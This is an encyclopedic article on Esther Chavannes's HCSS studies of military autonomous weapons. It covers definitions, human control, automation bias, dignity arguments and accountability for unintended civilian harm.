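# Esther Chavannes and her work on military autonomy at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies

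## Her career, her co-authors and the terms of her work

Esther Chavannes is a journalist at KRO-NCRV, a Dutch public broadcaster, and a former strategic analyst at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a security think tank in the Netherlands. At HCSS she co-wrote two works on autonomous machines in armed forces. She and Amit Arkhipov-Goyal wrote *Towards Responsible Autonomy* (2019), a study for the Dutch Ministry of Defence on the ethics of military robots. She then wrote *Governing autonomous weapon systems* (2020) with Klaudia Klonowska and Tim Sweijs, a paper on how governments could regulate weapons that pick their own targets. Both works are addressed mainly to Dutch officials and secondarily to other governments.

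HCSS opened in 2007 with a small team of senior experts and had more than 25 researchers by the end of 2020, according to its *Annual Report 2020* (2020). Its researchers work on geopolitics, defence, climate and energy, and cyber security. HCSS calls itself independent. It is funded by public and private clients and by foundation grants. It advises governments, the European Commission and NATO, and has close personal ties to the Dutch defence establishment. Its founder, Rob de Wijk, once headed the Defence Concepts Department of the Dutch Ministry of Defence, and by 2020 Tom Middendorp, a former Chief of Defence, was one of its advisers. The ministry also paid for one of Chavannes's two works and helped to pay for the other.

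### Career

Chavannes is credited on two HCSS reports from the autumn of 2018. Both belong to the *Global Security Pulse*, a monthly series on emerging risks that HCSS developed with the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch international relations think tank. For each issue, analysts went through hundreds of foresight sources by hand, coded the signals they found and had experts assess them.

*Global Security Pulse September 2018* (Bergema, Chavannes and colleagues, 2018) dealt with the links between crime and terrorism. It covered European disengagement strategies, the rise of right-wing extremism and the abuse of financial technology. Two of its four authors worked at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research and policy organisation, which dates the report to 4 October 2018. The next issue, *Global Security Pulse October 2018* (Bergema, Chavannes and colleagues, 2018),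 dealt with political violence in the countries around Europe. Its subjects included the premature return of refugees and the effects of large foreign-backed infrastructure projects.

The Clingendael Institute printed her main biographical note with research that two Dutch ministries commissioned in 2019, and HCSS's *About the authors* has the same text. The note describes her as a strategic analyst working on "topics where security, politics and law intersect". It lists the ethics of military robots as her most recent research, so it probably dates from around the time that study appeared. She also worked on security in Southeast Asia, EU rules for civilian technology, and right-wing political violence in the digital age. Military autonomy was one of her several subjects, and she came to it from politics and law.

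She also wrote a study of the multilateral system with de Wijk and Jack Thompson, a colleague at HCSS. They argued that a middle power like the Netherlands depends on international institutions that work well, and suggested ways for the Dutch to help revive them. HCSS's annual report for 2020 presents the study among the year's highlights, but it may have appeared earlier, since the report also presents the ethics study of September 2019.

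Chavannes's departure from HCSS is harder to date. The think tank's collected volume *Robotic and Autonomous Systems in a Military Context*, by Rademaker, Arkhipov-Goyal and colleagues, was published in January 2021 and lists her as a strategic analyst on the project team. But the project had run for two years, and the list may only show who took part at some point. An undated ICCT profile, *Esther Chavannes*, describes her as a journalist at KRO-NCRV who previously worked at HCSS. Neither biographical note gives her education or the dates she joined and left the think tank.

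### The Ministry of Defence project

The ethics study was part of a larger project, "The Military Application of Robotic and Autonomous Systems". HCSS carried out the project for the Ministry of Defence, which financed it. According to a notice at the front of the study, the authors alone are responsible for its content and opinions, and publication does not amount to the ministry's endorsement.

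Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal set out to discuss how the Royal Netherlands Army could integrate autonomous systems ethically. They start from the view that armed forces will go on adopting these systems, and they leave the decision to deploy them to the public, the government and the armed forces. The study presents parts of the case against adoption as one side of particular debates, but whether to adopt the systems is not its central question.

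The authors relied on a literature review and on an expert session that HCSS hosted on 13 June 2019. They wrote four fictional scenarios to test opinion on particular uses of the machines. Participants came from the ministry, the army, the Dutch applied-research organisation TNO, universities, non-governmental organisations and companies. They split into four groups, and every group worked through every scenario.

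Five people then did the quality assurance:

- Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London;
- Marijn Hoijtink of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam;
- Arthur van der Wees of the firm Arthur's Legal;
- Tom Middendorp, the former Chief of Defence;
- Lieutenant Colonel S.A.N. Mevissen of the Royal Netherlands Army.

Lieutenant Colonel E.P. Verdiesen, of the army and Delft University of Technology, and Joanna van der Merwe of Leiden University also gave feedback. None of the seven readers was an author, but not all were complete outsiders. Mevissen served in the army that the study advises. He, van der Wees and Verdiesen also sat on the project's sounding board, and Middendorp was an HCSS adviser by 2020. Schwarz was probably the most useful check on the work. In 2018 she had published an essay on the "(im)possibility" of meaningful human control over lethal autonomous weapons, which Chavannes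 and colleagues later cited when they listed the problems with the concept of meaningful human control.

The sounding board had 17 members and met five times to steer the research. Five members came from the army and three from PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns for stricter rules on autonomous weapons. Others came from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, TNO and the defence company Thales. Critics of the weapons therefore took part throughout, alongside people who would buy, use or build them. Rademaker and colleagues count more than 200 people in six expert sessions over the whole project. The project was also meant to make public debate more nuanced and to counter the prevailing image of "killer robots", so HCSS made podcasts and a documentary and held public symposiums.

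The project produced five public papers, and the volume of January 2021 collects them with a synthesis and six factsheets.

| Chapter | Subject | Authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | What armed forces use the machines for | Bianca Torossian, Frank Bekkers, Tim Sweijs, Michel Roelen, Alen Hristov, Salma Atalla |
| 2 | Ethics | Esther Chavannes, Amit Arkhipov-Goyal |
| 3 | New norms and arms control | Hugo Klijn, Maaike Okano-Heijmans, Bianca Torossian |
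| 4 | Cooperation between the parties involved over a system's life | Bianca Torossian, Frank Bekkers, Klaudia Klonowska |
| 5 | Practical implementation, with a scenario set in 2045 | Patrick Bolder, Michel Rademaker, Bianca Torossian |

The ethics chapter is Chavannes's only chapter in the volume. It is by far the longest, at about 66 of the 186 pages before the bibliography.

### The governance paper and its date

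The paper with Klonowska and Sweijs is not in the collected volume, although all three authors were on the project team. Its funding came from a different source, PROGRESS, a framework agreement under which the ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence commission research. The two *Global Security Pulse* reports of 2018 came out of the same agreement. The paper's disclaimer, much like the one in the ethics study, places responsibility on the authors alone. The paper is intended for policymakers in the Dutch ministries of Foreign Affairs, Defence and Economic Affairs and their counterparts in like-minded governments.

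The authors first wrote a position paper that surveyed existing law and the solutions others had proposed. On 2 December 2019 they presented it to about twenty legal, military, political and technical experts at a workshop at HCSS. The position paper became the middle sections of the published text, and the authors added the lessons they drew from the workshop, along with ten recommendations.

On 3 February 2020, a notice on HCSS's website announced the governance paper as just out (HCSS, *New paper*, 2020). The paper's copyright line is from 2020, and its bibliography includes a Human Rights Watch article of 2 January 2020, so the authors were still working on the text after the new year. The copy on HCSS's website has a file date of January 2021, most likely because it was uploaded again. The paper came out about five months after the ethics study, which it cites several times.

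### The co-authors

Amit Arkhipov-Goyal was a junior strategic analyst at HCSS and Chavannes's only co-author on the ethics study. Klaudia Klonowska, also a junior strategic analyst there, helped write the governance paper and the volume's chapter on cooperation between armed forces, industry and other parties. Tim Sweijs was HCSS's director of research, and his main interest was the changing character of conflict. He had contributed to both 2018 reports that Chavannes co-wrote, and he was also an affiliate of a centre for international strategy at Georgia Tech in the United States.

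Chavannes's name comes first on both works. She was plausibly the lead author of the ethics study, since alphabetical order would have put Arkhipov-Goyal first and Chavannes was the more senior of the two. The governance paper, which she wrote with her director of research, lists its authors alphabetically, so the order of names doesn't show that she led it. Neither title page lists who wrote which chapters. The positions in both works are therefore joint, and quoting any single sentence as her personal opinion would be a mistake.

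### Terms

Both works depend on the difference between a broad class of machines and a much narrower one inside it.

The broad class is **robotic and autonomous systems (RAS)**. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal took their definition from a report for the US Congress, which describes RAS as systems with a robotic element, an autonomous element or, more commonly, both. "Robotic" refers to the physical side and "autonomous" to the cognitive side. The term covers any degree of autonomy and any military job, with or without a weapon. One unarmed example is the THeMIS, an uncrewed ground vehicle. In the summer of 2019, the Dutch army's 13th Brigade trained in Scotland with two THeMIS vehicles, which provided logistic support for troops.

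The narrow class is **autonomous weapon systems (AWS)**, which the ethics study defines, following the US Department of Defense, as weapons that can choose and attack targets after someone has switched them on, with no further action by an operator. The Israeli Harpy, a flying munition that searches for enemy radars and dives into them, is an armed example. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal point out that more than thirty countries have operated supervised or fully autonomous systems over several decades, mostly for engagements too fast for human reactions, and that these systems raised little ethical concern in the past.

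The authors preferred the broad term because most of the ethical debate is about a small group of systems. They report that of roughly 500 RAS known to be in operation worldwide, 30% are meant for the use of force, and 45% of those are for offensive purposes. By their reckoning, about 14% of all systems therefore have a lethal offensive role, which is why their study of military ethics also covers logistics vehicles. They acknowledge that the figures are rough because some machines do several jobs. A drone, for example, can carry out surveillance one day and carry weapons the next. Counting systems also doesn't show how much harm each kind could do.

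These definitions vary even within a single project. The synthesis at the front of the collected volume requires RAS to have both a robotic and an autonomous element, and excludes software that has no physical body. It also defines a lethal autonomous weapon system more strictly than the ethics study defines an AWS. Under the volume's definition, a human decides to deploy the weapon knowing that nobody can stop the attack after launch. The US definition includes weapons that a supervisor can override. A defensive gun that fires by itself while an officer watches and can switch it off would thus count as an AWS in the ethics study but not as a lethal autonomous weapon in the volume. A ban on "autonomous weapons" would cover quite different weapons under the two definitions. Below, RAS and AWS have the broader meanings from the ethics study.

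The legal vocabulary is more settled. **International humanitarian law (IHL)** limits the methods and means that parties to a conflict may use, in order to protect people and property. Three of its rules come up constantly in arguments about AWS:

- Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
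- Precaution obliges states to choose the means and methods that they expect to do the least damage to civilians.

An **Article 36 review** examines whether a new weapon would be lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires states to carry out this review. Chavannes and colleagues argue that this duty already covers autonomous weapon systems. When they wrote, no international rule explicitly banned such weapons, so states had to rely mainly on this review and the general rules of international humanitarian law to regulate them.

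The main forum for negotiating anything more specific was the CCW expert group, a group of governmental experts that discusses autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That treaty restricts particular kinds of arms, such as landmines and blinding lasers. The group's discussions produced eleven guiding principles, which France and Germany opened for wider endorsement in September 2019, the month of the ethics study. The talks had stalled by the time of the governance paper, which attributes this partly to major powers that wanted to keep their options open and partly to disagreement over what "meaningful human control" of a weapon requires.

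## Human control over military systems

Chavannes and her co-authors treat human control as the practical side of human agency, which is people's capacity to make decisions and take responsibility for them. The ethics study begins with what a military machine can do alone, because that partly determines how much control people have over it.

### Degrees of autonomy

Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal define autonomy as the independence that people grant a system to carry out a task. They borrow a distinction from the defence analyst Paul Scharre:

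- An automatic system reacts at once, and very predictably, when a sensor reading crosses a threshold.
- An automated system considers a range of inputs before it acts.
- An autonomous system pursues a goal and directs itself, and its operator may not understand how it reached a conclusion.

The boundaries between automation and levels of autonomy are blurred. The authors say that many weapons described as autonomous are actually sophisticated automated systems, and that one machine can combine several levels of autonomy. They consider the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, less than fully autonomous because only some of its functions are highly independent.

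They also separate freedom of operation, in which a machine runs unsupervised but within strict rules, from freedom of "thought", in which it works out its own course of action in ways people can't follow. They equate freedom of "thought" with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. This is too hasty, because a neural network that only recognises vehicles can be just as hard to follow, as their own discussion of such networks makes clear.

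They classify particular machines by four degrees of control, adapted from a US Department of Defense roadmap. Each degree describes a person's place in the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of military decision-making.

| Degree | Human role | Example in the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct control | An operator controls the whole loop | RQ-11 Raven, a small remote-controlled drone |
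| Semi-autonomous | An operator handles part of the loop | Hero-400EC, a flying munition that guides itself after launch to a target a person has already identified |
| Supervised autonomous | The loop can run by itself, but a person watches and can step in | Aegis, a US naval air-defence system |
| Fully autonomous | Nobody takes part in the operation, though most advanced armed forces want a person to start the system and shut it down | Software that learns to defend networks against new malicious programs; drone swarms, then still in development |

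A weapon can move between these rows. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025), a policy note that HCSS published, describes the Kargu-2, a munition that hovers over an area and dives into a target. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it to attack without human supervision. The manufacturer replied that an operator carries out every mission, but it had earlier advertised both autonomous and manual modes. Bode finds that most such munitions appear to have a latent ability to strike without authorisation. The degree of autonomy may therefore be a setting, which outsiders can't verify by looking at the hardware.

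The study's estimate that about 14% of known systems had a lethal offensive role applies to 2019. It predates the use of AI targeting software in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran and does not show today's share.

Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal also thought that machines were unlikely to match human intelligence within a decade, or before about 2029. As of December 2026, that forecast looks much less certain than it did. General-purpose AI now does some mathematics and programming at or above the level of human experts, though it still fails at other work. They used the forecast to turn attention to design, operators' understanding, and cooperation between people and machines. That practical conclusion has held up better, since most recent worries about military AI concern those subjects.

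### Where to look for control

The study's main proposal is to look for human control in three places: over the system's life cycle, in its sub-systems and within the OODA loop. It uses the example of an army that wants to buy a missile-carrying drone to patrol an area.

Over the life cycle, the army has five opportunities to exercise control:

- **Design.** Future operators help to set the requirements. They might insist that the drone cannot release a missile without an operator's command.
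- **Manufacturing.** Private contractors often do this work, so the army has to oversee them and check the factory settings, such as how certain the software must be before it labels something a target.
- **Testing.** The people who will use the drone learn to predict how it responds, in conditions close to those of a real operation.
- **Operation.** Commanders follow international humanitarian law and adapt the drone to its surroundings. The army reassesses the risks after maintenance and updates, since even a small change can alter the drone's behaviour.
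- **Decommissioning.** The army decides what happens to the drone and its parts. Selling them to another force passes the ethical risks on to the buyer.

The sub-system view divides the drone into functions such as flight control, sensing, mission planning and payload. An autopilot has measurable goals, such as holding a course or avoiding a collision, so engineers can test it thoroughly and identify failures without settling ethical questions about war. Firing a missile requires someone to judge whether the people below are combatants, whether any of them are surrendering and whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive. These judgements depend on context, and a mistake can't be undone. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal therefore advise the Dutch army to automate movement and sensor controls while it settles the harder questions about weapons delivery.

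In the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a drone observes with its cameras and orients by using software to classify what they record. If the drone is semi-autonomous, a person then decides whether to attack. If it is a supervised autonomous weapon, the drone makes that decision and the person can only override it.

The division between these functions is not always clear. The study lists computer vision among the functions that an army could automate without major ethical concerns. But if the software labels a farmer's tool a rifle, the operator who approves the strike is relying on false information. The study partly acknowledges this when it says that control at the "decide" stage requires an understanding of the sensor outputs behind the decision. Flight control can also raise ethical concerns. A munition that dives into its target attacks by flying, so its movement and payload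 can't be governed separately.

### The dispute over "meaningful human control"

Article 36, a non-governmental organisation named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (2025). By 2019, Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had proposed some basic principles: conscious human decisions with timely intervention, adequate information about the weapon and its context, predictable and reliable technology, and accountability.

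Governments disagreed about how much control to require, at what point and by whom. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal accuse some states of benefiting from the vagueness. These are the positions they reported in 2019:

| State | Position | Complication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | Control is present if people consider the target, the weapon and the likely collateral damage before deployment | The source is two advisory bodies, not the government itself |
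| UK | British weapons will always be under human control | "Autonomous" covers only systems that understand higher-level intent, which excludes most existing ones |
| US | Prefers "appropriate human judgment"; requires rigorous testing and traceable feedback on a system's status | Opposed new law at the time |
| Israel | Also prefers "appropriate human judgment" | Argued that development already builds this in, so a further requirement is unnecessary |
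| China | Wants a strict definition in place of "vague concepts" | Backed a ban on use in 2018, while its air force signalled on the same day that it would develop such weapons |
| Russia | Intends to develop autonomous weapons | The authors saw little interest in human control under any definition |

The authors consider the Dutch position close to the ICRC's principles, but it is weaker in one respect. Its conditions all concern what people do before deployment, so a weapon that nobody could stop after launch might meet them, whereas the ICRC's principles include timely intervention. The entry for Russia is based on thinner evidence than the others, mainly manufacturers' announcements and the writing of Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who opposes these weapons.

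Some of the wording has since changed. The Australian Army's site The Cove reported in 2026 that the US still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", under a directive reissued in 2023. British policy from 2024 refers to "appropriate human oversight", and the wider British framework now also uses "meaningful human control", to be achieved through human involvement that suits the context. The allies' terms are now more alike, but words like "appropriate" don't specify how much judgment or oversight is required.

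In the governance paper, Chavannes and colleagues tried to clarify what human control means by tabulating the requirements for it in four sources: the ICRC, Article 36, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) and an article about NATO's targeting process. They found three recurring elements.

The first is **system functions**. ICRAC wanted people to be able to abort an attack quickly, and the ICRC wanted a predictable system that allows intervention. Article 36 asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology. The NATO article stressed that the machine should present its output clearly.

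**System understanding** covers what operators know about the weapon. Article 36 took this to include the kinds of objects the weapon will identify as targets and how it will apply force. ICRAC wanted people to notice and react to changes that affect whether a target is legitimate.

The demands for situational awareness differ most. ICRAC required full awareness of the target area at the time of each specific attack. Article 36 required a clear military objective and a definition of possible unintended consequences, which could both be settled at the planning stage. A munition that finds its own target an hour after launch would fail ICRAC's test but might pass Article 36's, so the two groups could agree on the three headings and still disagree about whether such a weapon is acceptable.

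Others doubt the phrase itself. Australia preferred to speak of a "system of control" spread over many stages. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing "control" with "command", on the grounds that it is paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then restrict their autonomy to preserve control. This fairly describes the military's dilemma, but it doesn't show that the restriction is wrong.

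### Objections to human control

Chavannes and her co-authors were sceptical of the "kill switch", their own central idea. They warned that it may give the appearance of control while the operator lacks the time or knowledge to use it well. Research from 2025 and 2026 supports much of this worry, though unevenly.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to trust a computer too much and overlook evidence against it. The study's main example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the study, the ship's Aegis system mistook the airliner for a fighter and the crew failed to question it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) argue that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output, which they call algorithm aversion. If they are right, the case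 illustrates a different danger, and teaching the crew to be more suspicious of machines would not have helped.

The study's other military case fits its argument better. A US Patriot air-defence system shot down British and American jets over Iraq, killing three aircrew, after poorly trained operators failed to intervene. (The study dates this to 2004, but Bode places the friendly-fire incidents in the 2003 invasion.)

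Kahn and colleagues also tested automation bias in an experiment. In 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong, and they could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had taken the same test in 2022.

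The cadets changed their answers just over half as often as the civilians. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6% when testing was still under way. This information made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education may be the reason.

The cadets may have switched answers less partly because they were more often right to begin with. In the practice rounds they got 77% of the answers right, compared with 52% for the civilians. The experiment also couldn't reproduce the fear and fatigue of combat. It is decent evidence that susceptibility to automation bias varies between groups, but weak evidence that training will solve the problem in war. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when automation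 was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so improving the machine could make its supervisor less vigilant.

The objection that machines work too fast for human review has gained the most force. Chavannes and colleagues doubted that people would have time to check whether an algorithm's recommendation was necessary and proportionate. Bode finds that operators of air-defence systems often have only a couple of seconds to authorise force, after long periods with little to do. Time pressure has since spread to decision-support software, which recommends targets but leaves the attack to people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US military reportedly used one such system, Maven, extensively in its war against Iran. It gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

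Kahn and colleagues think the results of Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. They think early reports suggesting that operators had only seconds to consider each target were probably wrong. If they are right, giving operators more time would not have fixed the problem, because commanders had already made the decisive choice.

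These systems fit poorly into the 2019 categories. A system that recommends targets still leaves the "decide" stage to a person, so the categories make it appear safer than a supervised autonomous weapon. But the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warns that the user of such a system can become a "passive approver". In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue that this has already happened in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, where a human is nominally in the loop but incentives, bias and opacity undermine oversight.

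The study next discusses **opaque algorithms**. It is often impossible to trace how a neural network reaches its answer, and the size of the software adds to the difficulty. The F-35 fighter, for example, needs about 24 million lines of code. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal thought it unrealistic to expect operators to understand such systems in detail. They suggested diagrams of the main steps, comparable to a car dashboard, which warns even drivers who know nothing about engines. The governance paper adds "explainable AI", such as software that shows an operator a 99.9% certainty that an object looks like a face.

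That example is unconvincing because a percentage doesn't explain anything and may be wrong. In *Hands on the Trigger*, the US advocacy group ARI (2026) points out that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment can produce confident but mistaken outputs in another. An operator who sees "99.9%" may then trust the error more. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite also suggests that simplistic or overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that make users check the output independently seem to help, but checking takes up the time that fast systems are meant to save.

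Finally, **systems change**. Software that learns in use may stop behaving as it did in tests, and an update to one function can unexpectedly affect another. Participants in the HCSS expert session wanted operators to retrain after every update but could not agree on how much training was reasonable. The study's example is the Boeing 737 MAX 8, which crashed twice after Boeing added an automated system that the pilot manual did not adequately explain. When the system wrongly forced the nose down, the pilots had too little time to override it. The example is more about poor disclosure than machine learning, but it supports the study's case for looking beyond the operator. ARI's warning extends the objection to software that never changes, since a war can move it into surroundings where nobody has tested it.

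### How much control is enough?

The three-part framework identifies where an army should look for control but doesn't specify how much is enough. The paper refers to "agreed upon degrees of control" over the life cycle without proposing any, and recommends that the Dutch army determine in advance where, how and by whom control is maintained. Two armies could follow the framework faithfully and reach opposite conclusions about the same drone. It is useful as a checklist, particularly for neglected stages like decommissioning, but it can't settle the dispute between governments.

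*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a report for SIPRI and the ICRC, came closer to a usable standard a few months after the governance paper. It recommends limits on what the weapon may attack, where and for how long; control of the environment, for example by keeping civilians out; and human supervision. It also sets out a legal minimum, which is that the user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in an attack and be able to limit them as the law requires. The patrol drone, with the same software and operator, might meet this test over an empty stretch of sea but fail it over a town. Somebody still has to decide how much certainty is reasonable, but that is easier to answer than whether control is "meaningful".

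*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores human control on five weighted dimensions: understanding (0.25), prediction (0.25), the ability to override (0.30), time to intervene (0.10) and later auditing (0.10). The weights are only illustrative because no published ones matched these dimensions. If each dimension runs from 0 to 1, a weapon that leaves its operator no time to intervene could still score 0.9, although an override is worthless without time to use it. It would make more sense to set a minimum for each dimension than to add up the scores.

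The minimum level of human control needed depends on the human's purpose, which Bode argues governments have rarely specified. A person who is there to stop the system in an emergency needs enough time and a working switch. One who is there to protect human dignity may need to personally decide whether to kill, and one who is there to take responsibility needs to know enough to answer for the result. Bode warns that if governments don't specify the purpose, the standard defaults to existing practice, in which a reduced form of control is already accepted.

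## Human dignity and responsibility for harm

The second half of the ethics study discusses two purposes of human control, protecting dignity and having someone who is responsible for the result. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal approach dignity mainly through international humanitarian law, which they see as an attempt to preserve respect for human life in war. They then ask who is responsible when a machine does harm that nobody intended.

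### Two arguments about dignity

People who disagree about autonomous weapons often mean different things by "humane". Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal imagine a system that cuts civilian deaths from twenty to ten. Supporters would point out that ten fewer civilians had died, but opponents would still object that a machine had killed the rest.

The opponents' argument, put as premises, runs roughly like this:

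1. A decision to end a life is inherently human, so the way someone reaches it matters as well as the outcome.
2. A fully autonomous weapon lacks the human judgement needed to follow the rules in a way that anyone can justify afterwards.
3. Delegating the decision to the weapon is therefore inhumane, even if fewer people die.

The supporters start from suffering:

1. Failing to reduce suffering in war, when one could, is inhumane.
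2. Fatigue and emotion cloud soldiers' judgement and lead to mistakes and serious harm.
3. A machine has neither weakness, and engineers could build a mission's rules of engagement into it.
4. If the machine reliably obeyed humanitarian law, using it would be ethically preferable to sending soldiers.

Casualty figures can't settle this, because the opponents' conclusion holds even if the machine saves lives. But opponents have to explain why a person's decision to launch the weapon isn't enough, when most people accept artillery fire at an enemy the crew can't see. Their best answer is probably that the artillery crew has been given a particular target, whereas nobody has chosen the particular people an autonomous weapon kills. The supporters' argument is weakest in its last premise, which applies only if a machine can reliably obey the law. Without such a machine, their argument justifies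 research but not deployment.

Opponents also fear that governments will use force more readily when they risk fewer of their own soldiers, and that an enemy could trick a warning system into starting a counter-attack. In one experiment, image-recognition software repeatedly mistook a turtle for a rifle. Supporters reply that a publicly known capability can deter attacks. This dispute is largely about whether wars start, while humanitarian law governs how armies fight them, so a weapon could obey that law and still make wars more frequent.

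The arguments about distance are less relevant to full autonomy than they seem. Opponents say that distance hides the enemy's face and weakens the psychological barrier to killing. Supporters say that a distant operator is under less stress and has more time to think. Both points apply to remotely operated drones, but with a fully autonomous weapon, an operator's calm doesn't help if the operator doesn't make the decision.

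Opponents add that a state may be unwilling or unable to explain what its machine did. Supporters answer that a machine's recommendation may be easier to explain than a commander's intuition, though Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal concede that opaque algorithms weaken this reply. Opponents also argue that robots can't build the relationships with local people on which a lasting peace depends, and supporters offer no answer to this in the study. The authors consider this argument especially relevant to the Dutch army, whose approach to peacebuilding relies on understanding local sensitivities.

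### What the dispute means for the law of war

The authors organise their legal discussion around four principles.

The authors thought machines were at a disadvantage in applying the principle of distinction. Autonomous systems identified targets by pre-programmed criteria, which combatants rarely fit neatly. Systems that learn might adapt better, but the authors thought it unlikely that a weapon would be able to identify valid targets across varied settings in the foreseeable future.

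Proportionality involves two problems. The "easy" one is how to minimise harm to civilians by choosing the right weapon and target. Machines may come to do this better than people because they can quickly calculate blast effects and likely casualties. The "hard" one is whether to use force at all, given what the attack would contribute to the wider mission. The legal standard is the judgement of a reasonable commander acting in good faith on the information available, and the authors would leave that judgement to people. The supporters' argument is therefore stronger on the easy problem than on the hard one.

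**Military necessity** allows force only against legitimate military objectives and only as far as it is needed. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal worry most that the speed of autonomous systems may distort human supervisors' sense of what counts as an imminent threat. Supporters of these systems see their speed as a reason to use them, because attacks are getting faster too.

The principle of **humanity** forbids unnecessary suffering. It also includes the Martens Clause, which protects people in cases no treaty covers, based on custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". Some lawyers read the clause as grounds for banning certain weapons, and others as only a reminder that customary law applies. A middle reading is that it can support a case against a weapon but can't prohibit one by itself. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal see its main value as stopping states from assuming that anything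 not forbidden by treaty is allowed. It also gives opponents of autonomous weapons their best legal argument, since even an accurate machine might offend the public conscience.

The authors don't choose between the two views of dignity, but they conclude that no offensive autonomous weapon then ready for deployment could satisfy humanitarian law in offensive situations, so armies should not yet deploy one. This is too sweeping. The Harpy, which seeks out enemy radars, might well distinguish its targets lawfully in an area with no civilian equipment that resembles them. (The dignity chapter oddly describes the Harpy as an automated defence, although it seeks out targets.) The authors accept that existing weapons can distinguish military from civilian objects under particular circumstances. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that no such weapon could do so reliably in varied surroundings.

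### An accident that nobody intended

In a hypothetical case, a Dutch battalion launches an autonomous munition into a valley to destroy armoured vehicles. The software mistakes two buses for troop carriers, and thirty civilians die. The developers had worked carefully, the army had tested the weapon and reviewed its legality, and the operator couldn't recall it after launch.

Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal adopt the legal usage, in which responsibility is a duty to act with due diligence, accountability is a public assessment of whether someone's conduct was justified, and liability means that legal consequences follow. The accountability gap arises if nobody can clearly be held to account for the buses.

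The Dutch state is the most obvious candidate for responsibility. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation. Chavannes and colleagues found it unclear who counts as an agent of the state over a weapon's long life cycle. But in this case soldiers launched the munition on orders, so attribution should be fairly easy. In *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), a paper for a Dutch advisory committee, Boutin considers attribution harder when an operator lacks sufficient control. She adds that a state can be responsible for failures before deployment, such as not checking that the software it buys can comply with humanitarian law.

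A breach would be harder to prove. Humanitarian law doesn't forbid every mistake, and if the army took proper precautions, the strike may have been lawful. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has written two articles on this problem. The later one, *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), points to a gap built into the law of armed conflict, which makes nobody liable for lawful but unintended harm, however many civilians suffer. The families would face the same obstacle if a human pilot had made an honest mistake, so part of the accountability gap is older than autonomous weapons.

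Criminal law requires more than a causal link. As the blog Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains, someone may contribute to an unlawful attack without being legally responsible, because responsibility also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. This protects most of the people involved:

- **The operator** started the weapon but had little control over what it did next. Boutin doubts that this would meet the mental threshold for a war crime, although some lawyers would extend the threshold to people who foresee and accept a risk to civilians.
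- **The commander** can be liable for crimes that subordinates commit under his effective control. Here no subordinate committed a crime, and a machine can't form criminal intent. Prosecutors would have a better case if the commander knew the weapon was unpredictable and recklessly used it anyway.
- **The developers** would be liable if they had deliberately programmed the weapon to break the law. Boutin thinks that prosecuting them for anything less would probably amount to scapegoating, and prefers civil liability under domestic law.

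Even if the operator had been able to override the munition, criminal law might have discouraged them from doing so. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal note that an operator who intervenes with good intentions but makes things worse risks prosecution, while one who does nothing can blame the machine.

The governance paper overstates the problem when it says that the use of these weapons inherently lacks an intention to cause harm. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a village to kill its inhabitants intends harm. The responsibility gap mainly concerns accidents. The ethics study is more careful, and treats deliberate misprogramming and reckless operation as relatively easy cases.

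The campaign group Human Rights Watch argues that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate personal accountability for fully autonomous weapons. It values punishment for deterring future crimes and giving victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned. That reasoning is strong where somebody was reckless. If everyone in the bus case acted carefully, compensation would be a fairer response than prison.

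### Proposed remedies

**War torts** would provide that compensation. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer has to pay, even if no crime is proven. In her earlier article, *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016), Crootof warned that autonomous weapons might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She proposed making states liable for such harm.

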